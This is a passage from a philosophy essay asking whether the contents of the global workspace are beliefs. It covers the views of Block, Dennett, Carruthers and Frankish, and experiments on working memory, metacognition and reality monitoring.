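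Real brains are better designed than this, since an animal that mistook its own questions for answers would not survive long. Brains must therefore have something the robot lacks, and it is not among the four workspace conditions. Baars allows for such errors by letting each recipient interpret the broadcast for itself.

### Whether access already includes belief

Someone who accepts Block's account could reply that the robot does not have access to the message. His definition of access consciousness requires a content to be poised for use as a premise and for the rational control of action, and delivery alone does not make it so. Block included the word "rational" to exclude the way information guides a blindsight patient's guesses. He also says that access depends on what the executive system, which is in charge of reasoning and deliberate action, "is disposed to do with the representation".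 A robot that stops at a bridge because someone asked a question is not controlling its actions rationally. If workspace contents must be access conscious in Block's sense, they may already be used as beliefs are.

This is a good reason to deny that the robot is access conscious. It does not show that access is enough for belief, because the rational way to use a content depends on one's attitude to it. Believing that a bridge is closed makes it rational to avoid the bridge, but only wondering whether it is closed does not. A resident who wants it closed because of the noise might rationally write to the council. Block's definition therefore assumes that the system can already tell these attitudes apart, without explaining how.

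Stoljar has a different account of access, based mainly on attention, which helps to explain why access would be neutral. He points out that people can attend only to things they already see, believe, imagine, intend or have some similar attitude towards. Attending then makes them more likely to do what that attitude already disposed them to do. For example, someone who believes that one should no longer vote for the Labor Party is more likely to act on this belief when she attends to it. On Stoljar's view, a state is access conscious when attention has brought the person to the verge of using it in such ways.

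If this is right, access strengthens whatever attitude is already there. Someone who attends closely to an imagined flood will be readier to describe it or continue the story, but she will not fetch sandbags. Stoljar also says that the rational steps access prepares a person to take include the step from seeing something to believing it is there. A person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines still sees them as unequal but does not take the step to believing that they are.

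Stoljar borrows an example from Tyler Burge in which someone consciously imagines a rainy night in Salisbury while unconsciously thinking about philosophy. The person does not believe the imagined scene is real, but his unconscious thoughts may include several things he does believe.

### Fame and the inner audience

Dennett would reject premise 1, because he thinks being available is not enough to make a content conscious. He compares consciousness to fame rather than television. In his view, contents become conscious by gaining influence, which he also calls "clout", over other processes. They stay where they are in the brain and do not have to be converted into a special medium or sent to a special place.

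Dennett argues that a content is conscious only if other processes take it up, and that being available to them is not enough. He imagines a first-time novelist called Jim. On Tuesday, Jim is about to appear on the cover of *Time* and on Oprah Winfrey's television show, and his book is in the shops. On Wednesday, an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and for a month people pay attention to nothing else. Jim does not become famous, even though everything that would normally make someone famous was in place. Fame consists in its normal aftermath rather than causing it, and Dennett thinks the same is true of consciousness.

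Dennett also warns against requiring a further part of the mind to inspect a content and decide whether to believe it after other processes have taken it up. That part starts to look like an audience in what he calls the Cartesian Theatre, an imaginary place in the brain where everything comes together for a viewer. The viewer would need a mind of its own, which we would also have to explain. Dennett avoids this regress by dividing the viewer's work among processes much less intelligent than the whole person, and dividing it again until machines could do what is left. Baars compares the workspace to a theatre and includes a self-system in his theory, but he too denies that there is a single point where everything comes together or a little self that watches.

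Dennett's warning applies to anyone who says that the workspace delivers a content and "the system" then decides whether to believe it, without saying what does the deciding. But the argument about routing does not require an inner judge. The robot contains none, and the difference between treating a message as a report and treating it as a question is a difference in what the five programs do.

Fame also doesn't determine which attitude a person takes toward a content. Sherlock Holmes is famous, and most people who have heard of him know that he never existed. Similarly, a content could be just as famous in the brain without the person believing it. Dennett thinks that a theory of consciousness has to say what happens after a content becomes conscious, and he complains in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018) that people seldom ask this properly. For a theory of belief,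 the answer must distinguish what happens to a content that someone believes from what happens to one that she is enjoying as fiction.

Dennett does give the workspace more to do than routing. He writes elsewhere that it is not a Cartesian Theatre because what happens there is "informational integration", in which competing elements form coalitions and converge. If sight, touch and memory all indicate that the floor is wet, and their agreement helps this content to win, then its winning is some evidence that the floor is wet. Winning is not strong evidence in general, because the coalition behind a daydream might consist mostly of wishes. But the example suggests that the workspace can help to select true contents, even though being selected is not enough to make a content a belief.

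### The pattern of uptake

Dennett's emphasis on what happens after broadcast suggests another reply, which accepts the argument's conclusion but denies that it matters much. Perhaps it was a mistake to look for beliefs in the slot. A system might believe a broadcast content when its consumer systems together use the content as a believer would. This fits dispositional and interpretationist accounts of belief, which do not require any inner item to be the belief.

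After the engineer has repaired the robot, a report from the camera program that the bridge is closed affects all the other programs. The map program finds another route, the speech program warns people, the memory program stores a dated record, and the motor program keeps the robot away from the bridge. If the camera program later detects cars crossing, all four programs adjust. A question about the bridge, by contrast, leads only to a search for the answer. An observer could tell from this behaviour which messages the robot was treating as true, even if every message about the bridge had the same wording.

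This reply does not assume an inner audience, and it gives broadcast an important role. Without the shared slot, the camera program could detect a barrier while the speech program kept recommending the bridge, and it would be hard to say what the robot as a whole took to be true. Broadcast lets many processes respond to the same content at once. On this view, it helps produce the pattern that constitutes the belief, though it can also help produce the one that constitutes a supposition.

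It is less clear how complete the pattern has to be. Schwitzgebel mentions visual illusions in which people say one object looks smaller than another but open their fingers equally wide when they reach for either one. He suggests that this may support Dennett's view that contents can be more or less famous. Defenders of all-or-nothing ignition can answer that the information guiding the hand never entered the workspace. Carruthers rejects the comparison with fame because he also thinks entry to the workspace is all-or-nothing. But even if he is right about entry, the uptake that follows can be partial, so a content could affect what someone says without affecting much else that she does.

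Simply requiring more consumer systems to use the content would not help either, as Cohen's lawyer shows. She must differ from a believer in how those systems use the content, such as whether they still rely on it when she goes home and has to decide whether to lend her client money.

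## Whether beliefs can enter the workspace at all

The argument about routing is compatible with some workspace contents being beliefs, as long as something besides broadcast makes them so. But Peter Carruthers, who accepts global workspace theory, argues from it that, with one kind of exception, beliefs and decisions never enter the workspace. In *On central cognition* (2014), he concludes that the mind has no workspace "within which goals, decisions, intentions, or non-sensory judgments can be active".

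Carruthers argues that when a person brings a standing belief to mind or makes an occurrent judgement, the belief or judgement itself does not enter the workspace. When a walker thinks "there is a snake on the path", her workspace contains a picture or a sentence, but on his view her judgement is outside it.

### From attention to imagery

Carruthers's argument concerns attention and working memory, which is the ability to keep information in mind after it has gone from view. Beninger (2019), in *A Philosophical Examination of Working Memory*, reconstructs it in detail. In outline, it runs:

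1. The brain broadcasts a representation only if attention boosts it.
2. Attention can boost activity only in mid-level sensory areas.
3. Working memory uses the same machinery as conscious perception, so its contents need the same boost.
4. So only representations with a sensory basis can enter the workspace, whether they come from the senses or from memory.

Carruthers uses "attention" to mean a network in the frontal and parietal parts of the brain that strengthens the activity of some groups of neurons and suppresses their competitors. In vision, the mid-level areas process things like colour, shape, motion and faces. They exclude the association areas further along, which deal with more abstract categories. He supports the second premise mostly by pointing to an absence of evidence. Many studies show attention changing activity in sensory areas, but he thinks none show it doing so in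 association areas.

The third premise extends the argument from seeing to thinking. While someone looks at a coffee cup, light from the cup drives activity in her visual areas, and attention causes this activity to be broadcast. Once the cup is gone, she can keep it in mind by keeping her attention on the same areas. For Carruthers, working memory is this same system running without a stimulus.

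Carruthers accepts that people have beliefs and amodal concepts, meaning concepts that do not belong to any one of the senses, but he holds that these cannot enter the workspace on their own. In *The sensory-based theory of conscious thinking* (2015), he gives the example of imagining a palm tree on a golden beach. The brain binds the concepts of a palm tree and a beach into the image, as it would if the person were looking at a real beach. In inner speech, the brain prepares to say a sentence, holds back the instructions to the muscles, and predicts what the sentence would sound like. The person then "hears" the sentence with its meaning bound into the sound.

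Conscious thought therefore consists of images and inner speech. A person's beliefs and goals unconsciously help determine which sentence she rehearses and where her attention goes. In an article for Oxford University Press, Carruthers writes that they "pull the strings in the background".

### Sensory areas and working memory

The third premise has good experimental support. In a 2009 study by Stephenie Harrison and Frank Tong, people saw two striped patterns at different angles, and then a cue indicated which one to remember. After 11 seconds, they had to compare it with a new pattern. A computer program correctly identified the remembered angle more than 80 per cent of the time, using activity in the early visual areas during the blank interval. In a second experiment, which The Psychologist describes, the researchers recorded activity while people looked at striped patterns that were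 irrelevant to their task. This activity closely matched that of the people who had been remembering the same patterns.

Brain imaging cannot show whether this sensory activity helps people to remember. Carruthers also appeals to experiments in which researchers disrupt a sensory area with a magnetic pulse. For example, Harris, Miniussi and colleagues (2002, *Transient storage of a tactile memory trace in primary somatosensory cortex*) asked people to compare the frequencies of two vibrations a second and a half apart. A pulse to the touch area serving the stimulated side of the body made people worse at this if it came 300 or 600 milliseconds into the interval, but a pulse to the same area on the other side of the brain made no difference.

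But pulses at 900 and 1,200 milliseconds made no difference either, even though people still had to remember the first vibration. The touch area seems to hold the memory at first and then pass it on. Carruthers's account survives if the memory goes to a higher touch area, but it may go to the frontal cortex instead. The title of another paper, *TMS-induced neural noise in sensory cortex interferes with short-term memory storage in prefrontal cortex*, gives a different explanation of why the early pulses do harm. On this explanation, the memory is in the prefrontal cortex all along, and the pulse sends noise to it. A 2023 imaging study, *Performing a vibrotactile discrimination task modulates finger representations in primary somatosensory cortex*, found that having to remember a vibration raised activity in the touch area while the finger was vibrating, but not between vibrations.

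These experiments show that sensory areas often take part in working memory. Carruthers needs the stronger claim that nothing gets into working memory without them. Studies of remembered stripes and vibrations are a poor test of that claim, because almost everyone would expect people to use sensory areas to remember how something looked or felt.

### Selecting information and supplying it

In *Being in the Workspace, from a Neural Point of View*, Wu argues that beliefs could be in the workspace even if Carruthers is right about attention. Dehaene and his colleague Claire Sergent wrote in 2004 that the workspace has no sharp anatomical boundary, because different circuits join it and drop out from moment to moment. A belief could therefore enter it without moving to a particular place in the brain. The neurons that carry the belief's content would only have to join the active network and provide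 information that the person's current task uses.

Wu then distinguishes two things a sensory area might do in a task. It might supply the information that the person reasons with, or it might only help to select information stored elsewhere. Suppose attention reaches the mid-level sensory areas first, and they pass its signals on to areas that store concepts. The sensory areas would then be active and necessary whenever someone used working memory, but all the information she reasoned with might still come from the conceptual areas.

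Harrison and Tong's results suggest that sensory areas supply information in some tasks, because the activity they recorded differed with the angle people were remembering. The results don't show whether this also happens when someone thinks about an abstract subject such as tax law.

Wu also complains that Carruthers does not explain what it is for a concept to be "bound into" an image. When a reader of Carruthers's blog post asked him, he answered, "That is a great question, and I wish I knew the answer!" Carruthers suggested that the neurons carrying the concept might fire in time with the neurons carrying the image. Wu's best guess is that the two sets of neurons are active together and that both send information forward to reasoning processes. But then concepts would feed directly into reasoning, which Carruthers denies.

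Wu does not claim to have shown that beliefs enter the workspace. To settle the matter, neuroscientists would have to find where the brain keeps its amodal concepts and what those areas connect to. They would also have to find out whether these areas hold information during a task, and whether they can do so only when sensory areas are also supplying information. Wu thinks neuroscientists are a long way from knowing these things.

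### Signs of a non-sensory workspace

There is some evidence that working memory can hold things in a non-sensory form. In an experiment by Andreas Nieder that Beninger describes, monkeys saw one to four dots or heard one to four tones. After a short delay, they had to report whether a new set of dots matched that number, and they were right about 90 per cent of the time. During the delay, some neurons in the prefrontal cortex fired most for one item, others for two, and so on. The same neurons responded to a given number whether the monkey had seen it or heard it.

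An imaging study by Sue-Hyun Lee, Dwight Kravitz and Chris Baker found something similar in people. Participants saw an object, such as a clock, and kept it in mind for three seconds. In one condition, they then had to decide whether a fragment of a picture came from that object, which required them to remember how it looked. In another, they had to decide whether a new object was of the same kind. When appearance mattered, the researchers could identify the remembered object from activity in a visual area but not from the prefrontal cortex. When only the kind of object mattered, they could identify it from the prefrontal cortex but not from the visual area. On Carruthers's account, the visual area should have been involved both times.

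Carruthers could reply that the scanner missed a faint or sketchy image. He has made a similar argument about aphantasia, in which people report having no mental images. When a reader with aphantasia said he could think of the dragon Smaug, and then of the dragon Puff, without picturing either, Carruthers answered that introspection is unreliable and that even a minimally dragon-like image might be enough to carry the concept. This may be right, but it makes his view hard to test. In a study by Christianne Jacobs and colleagues, a person with aphantasia had to remember a shape for four seconds and then say whether a dot would have fallen inside it. She was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for other people. Either she had imagery she was unaware of, or she remembered the shape in some other way.

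A study by Hakwan Lau and colleagues also provides direct evidence against the premise about attention. They asked people to press a button whenever they felt like it. In some trials, people reported when they had first felt the intention to press, and in the others, when they had moved. Attending to the intention increased activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, a part of the frontal cortex that helps to prepare movements and is well outside the sensory areas. Beninger concludes that attention can reach such areas, though he admits that far fewer studies have examined this than attention to sights and sounds.

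Carruthers's best argument against a second, amodal workspace is that it would make a difference to intelligence. In *Working memory and fluid g*, he points out that scores on working memory tests have a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.9 with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If people did much of their conscious reasoning in an amodal workspace, tests of purely sensory memory would miss it and should predict intelligence less well than more abstract tests do. He reports that they predict it just as well, as does skill at tasks such as ordering colour chips by shade or objects by weight. He concludes that no variation in intelligence is left for an amodal workspace to explain.

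That conclusion is too strong, since a correlation of 0.6 leaves almost two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Beninger adds that one of the supposedly sensory tests may not be sensory. People have to remember the positions of squares in a grid, which they could do by storing something like coordinates. If sensory and amodal memory both depend on how well people control their attention, tests of either should also predict intelligence about equally well.

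Dehaene himself has proposed that human thought uses abstract symbols. In *Symbols and Mental Programs* (2022), he and four colleagues argue that people have several inner languages of thought for domains such as geometry, music and mathematics. Each has a small stock of symbols, which people combine into something like short computer programs. For example, someone who hears high, low, high, low, high, low, high, low can store it as "repeat high-low four times". They argue that the length of the shortest such program predicts how hard people find a pattern, whereas simpler models without symbols can explain other primates' performance. In one task, people found the odd one out among six four-sided figures much more easily when the other five were squares than when the other five were irregular. Baboons that had learned the task showed no such advantage.

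If programs like these can enter the workspace, some of its contents have the recombinable parts that many philosophers think beliefs must have. Carruthers might answer that the programs depend on imagined sounds and shapes to enter. But even a workspace with only non-sensory contents might contain no beliefs, because someone can use a language of thought to wonder about a proposition without believing it. Showing that the workspace can hold non-sensory contents therefore removes one of Carruthers's reasons for excluding beliefs without showing that it contains any.

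### Saying that it is time to go home

Carruthers's other reason has nothing to do with how the brain directs attention. In *The Centered Mind*, he gives the example of someone who says in inner speech that it is time to go home. It seems to her that she is judging this, but Carruthers thinks she is not.

Someone who says "It is time to go home" has not thereby judged that it is, because a judgement settles the question and saying the sentence does not. She might be remembering something her mother used to say, or trying out a tactful way to get rid of her guests. Before the sentence can affect what she does, other processes have to work out what it means and whether she is asserting it, and even then she may stay where she is. If she does fetch her coat, the question may have been settled beforehand, by an unconscious judgement that led her to say the sentence, or afterwards, when other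 processes took the sentence as an assertion and acted on it.

Decisions work in the same way, according to Carruthers. Suppose someone says to herself, "I'll leave at six." This leads her to leave only if she believes she has decided to leave and wants to do what she has decided. A real decision would not need a further belief about what she had decided.

One might object that if needing further processing disqualifies a content from being a judgement, nothing in the workspace could be one, whatever its format, because consumer systems have to process every workspace content. Carruthers's argument is stronger if it rests on the particular kind of processing that inner speech needs. Consumer systems have to identify which attitude a sentence expresses before they can respond to it properly. The delivery robot mistook a question about a bridge for a report because its programs could not do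 this.

### Reading one's own mind

If judgements are never conscious, it is puzzling that people usually seem to know what they think. Carruthers explains this by proposing that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, which he calls interpretive sensory access. On this account, people learn what others believe from what they say and do, and learn what they themselves believe from their own behaviour and circumstances, as well as from inner speech and images that nobody else can observe. He exempts sensory states. The review of *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people don't learn about their own itches in the way they learn about other people's.

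People do not notice themselves doing this. In the interview *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, Ayan asks Carruthers why our access to our thoughts seems direct. Carruthers answers that the mind uses a shortcut. When someone says "I want to help you", it is hard enough to work out whether they are sincere without also having to work out whether they are right about what they want. So people assume that everyone knows their own mind, and they apply the same assumption to themselves.

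The evidence comes from experiments in which people misread their own attitudes. Gary Wells and Richard Petty had people nod or shake their heads while listening to a radio broadcast, and those who nodded agreed with it more. In *mind reader*, an interview with 3:16, Carruthers says that people who write down their thoughts with their left hand are less confident in them than people who use their right, apparently because the shaky writing looks hesitant. Strangers who read the writing also judge the left-handed writers to be less confident. Students who opposed higher tuition fees may report favouring them after writing an essay in support.

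These results show that people sometimes rely on interpretation but, as Georges Rey has pointed out, not that they always do. On Rey's view, people use a mixture of interpretation and direct access to their attitudes, and they rely on interpretation in these experiments. Carruthers thinks this is ad hoc, because Rey does not explain when people use which. Beninger replies that sensory states are also conscious only on some occasions, so it would be no surprise if attitudes were too. Another weakness of the experiments as evidence for Carruthers is that nodding might change what a person believes about the broadcast, and she might then report her new belief correctly.

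Carruthers adds that if people had a separate faculty for introspection, some disorders should damage it without affecting their understanding of others, or the reverse. He says this does not happen, and that autism and schizophrenia affect both. This gives some support to a single faculty, but both conditions also affect a great deal else. Some accounts of self-knowledge also rely on neither interpretation nor inner observation. On transparency accounts, for example, a person finds out whether she believes something by considering whether it is true.

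### Perceptual judgements

Carruthers allows an exception for what Wu calls "sensory embedded" judgements, as when someone sees a figure as a rabbit. The concept of a rabbit is then part of what the workspace broadcasts. This looks like a large concession. A walker who sees a snake on the path in good light has the concept of a snake bound into her experience, and she does not have to work out whether she is asserting that it is there. If her perceptual judgement is in the workspace, so is one of the beliefs that matter most to her at that moment.

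Experiments suggest that working memory holds things the mind has already interpreted. The lecture *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes a study in which people looked for two seconds at a drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. Whichever animal they saw, they could not find the other in their mental image afterwards, and noticed it only when they saw the drawing again.

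But someone who sees the drawing as a rabbit knows it is a drawing and does not believe that there is a rabbit in front of her. The Müller-Lyer lines also still look unequal to a person who has measured them. Binding therefore explains how a concept gets into the workspace, but to form a belief the person must also take the experience at face value, as she does with the snake but not the drawing. If she does so because of something the consumer systems do, then even a perceptual judgement is only partly in the workspace.

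The concession is also narrower than it seems. It would let in the belief that there is a snake on the path, but not the belief that snakes are more active in warm weather, because nobody can see that to be true. The walker presumably brings this second belief to mind in inner speech, so Carruthers's argument about going home applies again.

### Beliefs as policies

Keith Frankish thinks that conscious sentences can be much more closely connected with belief. In his 2004 book *Mind and Supermind*, he argues that people have beliefs at two levels. Lower-level beliefs are unconscious, come in degrees, and form without effort. At the upper level, a person believes something by having a policy of using it as a premise in her conscious reasoning, and she can adopt such a policy deliberately. For example, someone who tells herself that it is time to go home may commit herself to reasoning from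 that sentence, so she rules out starting another task and works out which bus she can catch.

Cohen's lawyer, who accepts that her client is innocent without believing it, has a policy like this. Frankish distinguishes her from a believer by the scope of the policy. Someone who believed the client was innocent would also rely on that premise when she wanted to reason only from truths, but the lawyer would not.

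Carruthers can reply that the policy guides the woman at work only because of lower-level states, namely her unconscious belief that she has committed herself and her desire to keep her commitments. Frankish agrees that these states sustain the policy, but he still considers it a belief. They disagree about whether a belief can be made of other beliefs and desires. On Schwitzgebel's account it might well be, because a belief is a pattern of dispositions, whatever produces them.

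Even if Frankish is right, the sentence in the workspace is not the belief, because the belief is a policy that can last for years after the sentence has gone. But the workspace would then be where people adopt these beliefs and reason from them, a bigger role than Carruthers gives it.

### If Carruthers is right

If Carruthers is right, most workspace contents are not themselves beliefs. They are evidence of a person's beliefs in roughly the way her remarks are, because her beliefs usually help to produce them. Someone who could read her inner speech would learn a lot about what she believes, but could make the same mistakes as any listener. For example, an anxious man who keeps telling himself that his plane is going to crash may not believe it, and his having booked a hotel at his destination is evidence that he doesn't.

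Workspace contents can also cause beliefs. In the interview, Carruthers says that conscious reflection affects behaviour and that conscious and unconscious processes "operate in tandem". A walker who reminds herself that snakes like warm stones may come to believe that there is one under the wall, after other processes draw that conclusion from the reminder. Both the old belief and the new one would be outside the workspace. If something distracted her from the reminder, she would still believe that snakes like warm stones.

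His argument from attention applies only to brains in which attention works as he describes, so it would not apply to a workspace with a direct route for non-sensory contents. His argument about inner speech is harder to avoid, because it applies to any workspace whose consumer systems must determine whether a content is an assertion before using it as one.

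## Taking a broadcast content to be true

A walker who sees a snake and a walker who pictures one may both have "there is a snake on the path" in the workspace, but only the one who sees it takes it to be true. Research on metacognition, a system's representation or evaluation of its own states, suggests that the difference could come from an estimate of reliability attached to the content, or from the brain marking the content as coming from the world rather than from the walker's imagination.

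### Weighing one source against another

Shea and Frith argue in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition* (2019) that the workspace needs estimates of reliability to work well. It brings together information from systems that otherwise have little contact, so that a person can compare it and draw conclusions. These systems often produce conflicting information, and some are more reliable than others.

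Suppose someone is trying to locate a bird in a long hedge. Judging by sight, it is 10 metres along, but judging by sound, it is 14 metres along. Her visual estimates have a variance of 1, meaning that they scatter little around the true position, and her estimates from hearing have a variance of 4. The standard way to combine the two is to weight each estimate by one divided by its variance:

(10 × 1 + 14 × ¼) ÷ (1 + ¼) = 13.5 ÷ 1.25 = 10.8

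If she ignored reliability and took the plain average, she would get 12. If the errors of sight and hearing are independent, the weighted estimate has a variance of 0.8, which is lower than that of sight alone. The plain average has a variance of 1.25, which is higher than if she had ignored the sound.

The brain weights signals in roughly this way when it combines sight with touch. Shea and Frith expect the same principle to apply in the workspace, where the material is more varied. In their example, a man about to buy a chocolate bar for his nephew remembers that the boy likes sweets but is allergic to nuts. He is unsure whether the bar contains nuts but quite sure that he would regret causing an allergic reaction, so he doesn't buy it. To decide, he has to weigh a memory, a guess about an ingredient and a predicted feeling against one another.

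In their model, each specialised system works with many hypotheses at once and tracks how probable each one is. It broadcasts only a single simplified estimate because the workspace has limited capacity. If the hearing system broadcast only "14 metres", other systems would have no information about how reliable that estimate was, so the broadcast also needs to include a measure of confidence.

This confidence is about the representation rather than the bird. A visual system can represent a 70 per cent probability that some dots are moving left without evaluating its own performance. The person also does not need to think "I believe that the bird is at 14 metres", which would be ascribing a belief to themselves.

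### Global availability and self-monitoring

In *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017), Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider distinguished global availability, which they called C1, from self-monitoring, which they called C2. They argued that either can occur without the other. If they are right, a content can be in the workspace without any indication of how far to trust it. Shea and Frith accept that C2 can occur without C1, since the brain also tracks the reliability of some unconscious signals, but they deny that C1 can occur without C2.

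Dehaene and his colleagues disagree with Shea and Frith partly about what imperfect self-monitoring shows. People are often wrong about which of their memories are accurate, partly because they trust memories that come to mind easily. Similarly, they are more likely to judge a proposed anagram solution correct if it appears a tenth of a second sooner. Dehaene and his colleagues took errors of this kind as evidence that C1 and C2 can occur separately. Shea and Frith reply that a memory still has a confidence estimate even when that estimate is misleading, which seems right.

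They also have some positive evidence. When people judge what they see, their confidence tracks their accuracy less well if they have to manipulate unrelated items in their heads at the same time. Just remembering the items does not have this effect, which suggests that the confidence estimates depend on the part of working memory used to compare and combine things. About 100 milliseconds after a mistaken response, electrodes on the scalp pick up a signal that is larger when the person is less confident. This signal occurs even if nobody asks for a confidence rating, as long as the person consciously perceived the stimulus.

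These findings show that confidence often accompanies workspace contents. Shea and Frith concede that it would be hard to test whether it always does, and that a system could reason without tracking reliability, though less well. On their argument, confidence is a feature of a well-designed workspace but isn't strictly required for having one.

Confidence estimates for every workspace content would not show which contents the person believed. A couple might suppose that their rent will rise by a tenth. They may think this very unlikely, but they treat it as settled while they work out what they would do. They also rely more on their salary figures, which they are sure of, than on their guess at what a removal van costs. The premise of a supposition can therefore have a low estimate of reliability and still get full weight in reasoning.

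### Marking a signal as real

Lau's own theory, perceptual reality monitoring, addresses the difference between perceiving and imagining more directly. It starts from the fact that neurons often represent things that are not there. As the philosopher Matthias Michel explains in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, cells that normally respond to faces sometimes fire just as strongly when no face is in view. Visual areas also carry information about objects a person is remembering or expecting. If people believed everything these signals indicated, they would constantly believe in things that weren't there.

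In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain why the brain evolved to reuse its perceptual systems for imagination instead of having a separate system. Someone who wants to know whether a couch will fit through her front door can find out by imagining it at different angles, but only if she draws on what she has learned about how objects look as they turn. A separate imagination system would need its own copy of all this knowledge, since a copy of the current image alone would not show how the couch looks from another angle. Because the brain uses the same systems to perceive and to imagine, it needs some way to avoid taking what it imagines to be real.

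Lau proposes that a mechanism called the discriminator distinguishes signals that reflect the world as it is right now from those that are internally generated. It probably relies on several cues, such as how far a signal stands out from background noise and whether it changes when the person wants it to. Its output works like a pointer in a computer program, which gives the address of stored information without copying it. If the signal for a red dot is at address 101, the output amounts to "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated". A general system for forming beliefs then looks up the address and finds the red dot.

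According to Michel, the result is a "stubborn" disposition to believe that there is a red dot. Philosophers say that an experience like this has assertoric force, because it presents its content as true, much as a speaker presents a sentence as true by asserting it. Michel imagines a robot built this way that knows nothing red is in front of it but can still report an urge to believe that something red is there.

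This would explain why a walker usually takes a snake she sees to be real, but not one she pictures. The theory covers only perception, so other mechanisms would have to deal with memories and thoughts about things nobody can see. According to *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, one influential view is that memories have no label showing where they came from, and people infer the source from cues such as the amount of sensory detail. If so, a walker who remembers a snake on the path may have to work out whether she saw it or imagined it.

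### Imagined bananas and tilted stripes

Psychologists have studied confusions between imagery and perception for more than a century. In 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a spot on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. None noticed the pictures. Teng reports in *A metacognitive account of phenomenal force* that when the picture showed an upright banana, many participants said they were imagining an upright banana. Most were astonished, and some angry, when the experimenters asked whether they were sure they had imagined all of it.

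Sydney Segal and colleagues later found similar confusions even after warning people that there might be a picture. One participant, asked to imagine a beach ball while a faint blue circle was on the screen, reported a blue ball and denied that there was any projection. Several others imagining a city skyline while a faint red tomato was on the screen described Manhattan at sunset.

In these cases, people took something real to be imaginary. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, designed an experiment that could reveal both this confusion and the reverse. People who know that real pictures may appear start to look out for them, so the researchers tested each person only once. Online participants repeatedly imagined a pattern of tilted stripes while watching flickering visual noise, and rated the vividness of their imagery from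 1 to 5 each time. On the tenth and last trial, real stripes gradually appeared in the noise until they were barely visible. These had the same tilt as the imagined stripes for some participants and were at right angles to them for others. The researchers then asked whether there had really been stripes on the screen.

They compared three hypotheses. If the brain keeps imagery and perception separate, the tilt of the imagined stripes should make no difference. If it discounts any signal that matches what the person is trying to imagine, as Perky's results suggest, people should miss the real stripes more often when the two tilts match. The third possibility is that the brain adds the two signals and judges the total to be real if it passes a threshold. In the simulations, this "reality threshold" was 2.5. An imagined pattern with a strength of 2 and a faint real one with a strength of 1 each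 fall short, but their total of 3 passes.

The results fit the third hypothesis. The final sample had 272 people. Among those with matching stripes, 41 per cent said that the stripes were real, compared with 25 per cent of the others. In the matching group, those who said that the stripes were real had rated their imagery as more vivid than those who said they had imagined them, with averages of 3.12 and 2.16. To check whether they had rated the real stripes by mistake, the researchers ran a second experiment with no real stripes, and continued until 40 usable participants had reported seeing some. In the final sample of 339, those who wrongly reported stripes again gave higher vividness ratings, averaging 2.80 compared with 2.29.

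In a later brain-imaging study, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, Dijkstra and other colleagues traced these judgements to the combined strength of imagined and perceived signals in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area near the temples. She told Scientific American that activity there "predicts whether you think something's real, even when it's imagined". In *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, Nakamura and Lau (2025) say that higher brain regions monitor these signals, as one would expect from Lau's theory.

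This is good evidence that the strength of a signal affects what people take to be true, because the participants were answering a question about what was on the screen. But other beliefs affect people's answers too. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that people in 1910 may have thought they were imagining Perky's pictures because they had no reason to suspect a hidden projector. These people may have experienced the pictures as real while judging that they were not. One of them said, "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real".

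Belief also takes more than a strong signal. David Hume held that people experience vivid appearances as real and fainter ones as imaginary. *Imagery*, a review of this research, reports that Thomas Reid found it nonsensical to treat belief and imagination as one idea at different degrees of liveliness. People can vividly imagine things they know to be impossible, and they can usually change an image at will, which they cannot do with the world. Dijkstra and colleagues now think that no single cue is enough. Strength is unreliable when an image is unusually rich, as is a sense of control when an image comes to mind unbidden. They suggest that the brain combines several cues in a way that depends on the task.

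### Feeling real without being believed

Reality monitoring explains why some experiences feel real, but people do not always believe those experiences. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines believes they are equal but still sees them as unequal, and the inequality seems no less real. A lucid dreamer knows that a scene is not real even though it feels real.

The reverse also happens in derealisation, in which a person's surroundings feel unreal. Patients quoted by Teng describe seeing everything "through a fog" and walking about in a world that they recognise but do not feel. Tests show that they can reliably identify faces, and many have nothing wrong with their eyes. Such a patient may look at falling snow without feeling that it is really there, but she still knows that it is snowing and will put on a coat.

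Teng concludes that assertoric force is a separate state from perception. She thinks metacognitive mechanisms produce it as they monitor perception and imagination. This would explain why perceptual experience can lack this force, as in derealisation, and why imagined things sometimes have it. In a 1941 experiment, Douglas Ellson repeatedly paired a light with a faint tone, and many people later reported hearing the tone when only the light came on.

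Perky's experiment supports this view less clearly, because her participants may have perceived the pictures unconsciously and worked them into their imagery. Teng replies that the projected picture caused and sustained the experience, so it makes sense to count the experience as perception. Derealisation is the stronger case, since nobody doubts that these patients see the snow.

Assertoric force is not necessary for belief, because the patient in the snow believes without it. It is not sufficient either, since a person looking at the Müller-Lyer lines does not believe what they see, even though the content has force. In ordinary perception, though, force is usually a good enough reason to believe. If Teng is right, it also has a feature one would want in a mark of acceptance, since the brain can add it to a broadcast content or remove it without changing the content.

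### Guessing, believing and experiencing

Blindsight separates these states in another way. When a patient correctly guesses that an X is in the blind part of his visual field, the information affects his answer, but he neither sees the X nor believes it is there.

Lau explains blindsight as a failure of calibration. Suppose that before the injury, noise in a visual area had a strength of about 10 and real signals about 20, so the discriminator learned to accept anything above 15. The injury then reduces the noise to 2 and the signals to 6. A signal is now three times as strong as the noise, so it still carries plenty of information, but it stays well below 15. If the discriminator does not learn the new noise level, it rejects every signal from that area as unreliable. The patient can still guess well because the signal reaches other processes.

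Betting experiments show how little blindsight patients trust information from their blind field. Someone who believed that there was an X would bet on it, but Michel reports that these patients cannot bet accurately on whether their answers are right when the stimulus is in the blind field.

Block's imaginary superblindsighter, who just finds himself knowing that there is an X, believes it. He would bet on it, warn people about it and use it as a premise. He has no visual experience of the X, so on Lau's theory his discriminator cannot have marked the visual signal as real. He must trust the thought for some other reason, perhaps because he has learned that such thoughts turn out to be right.

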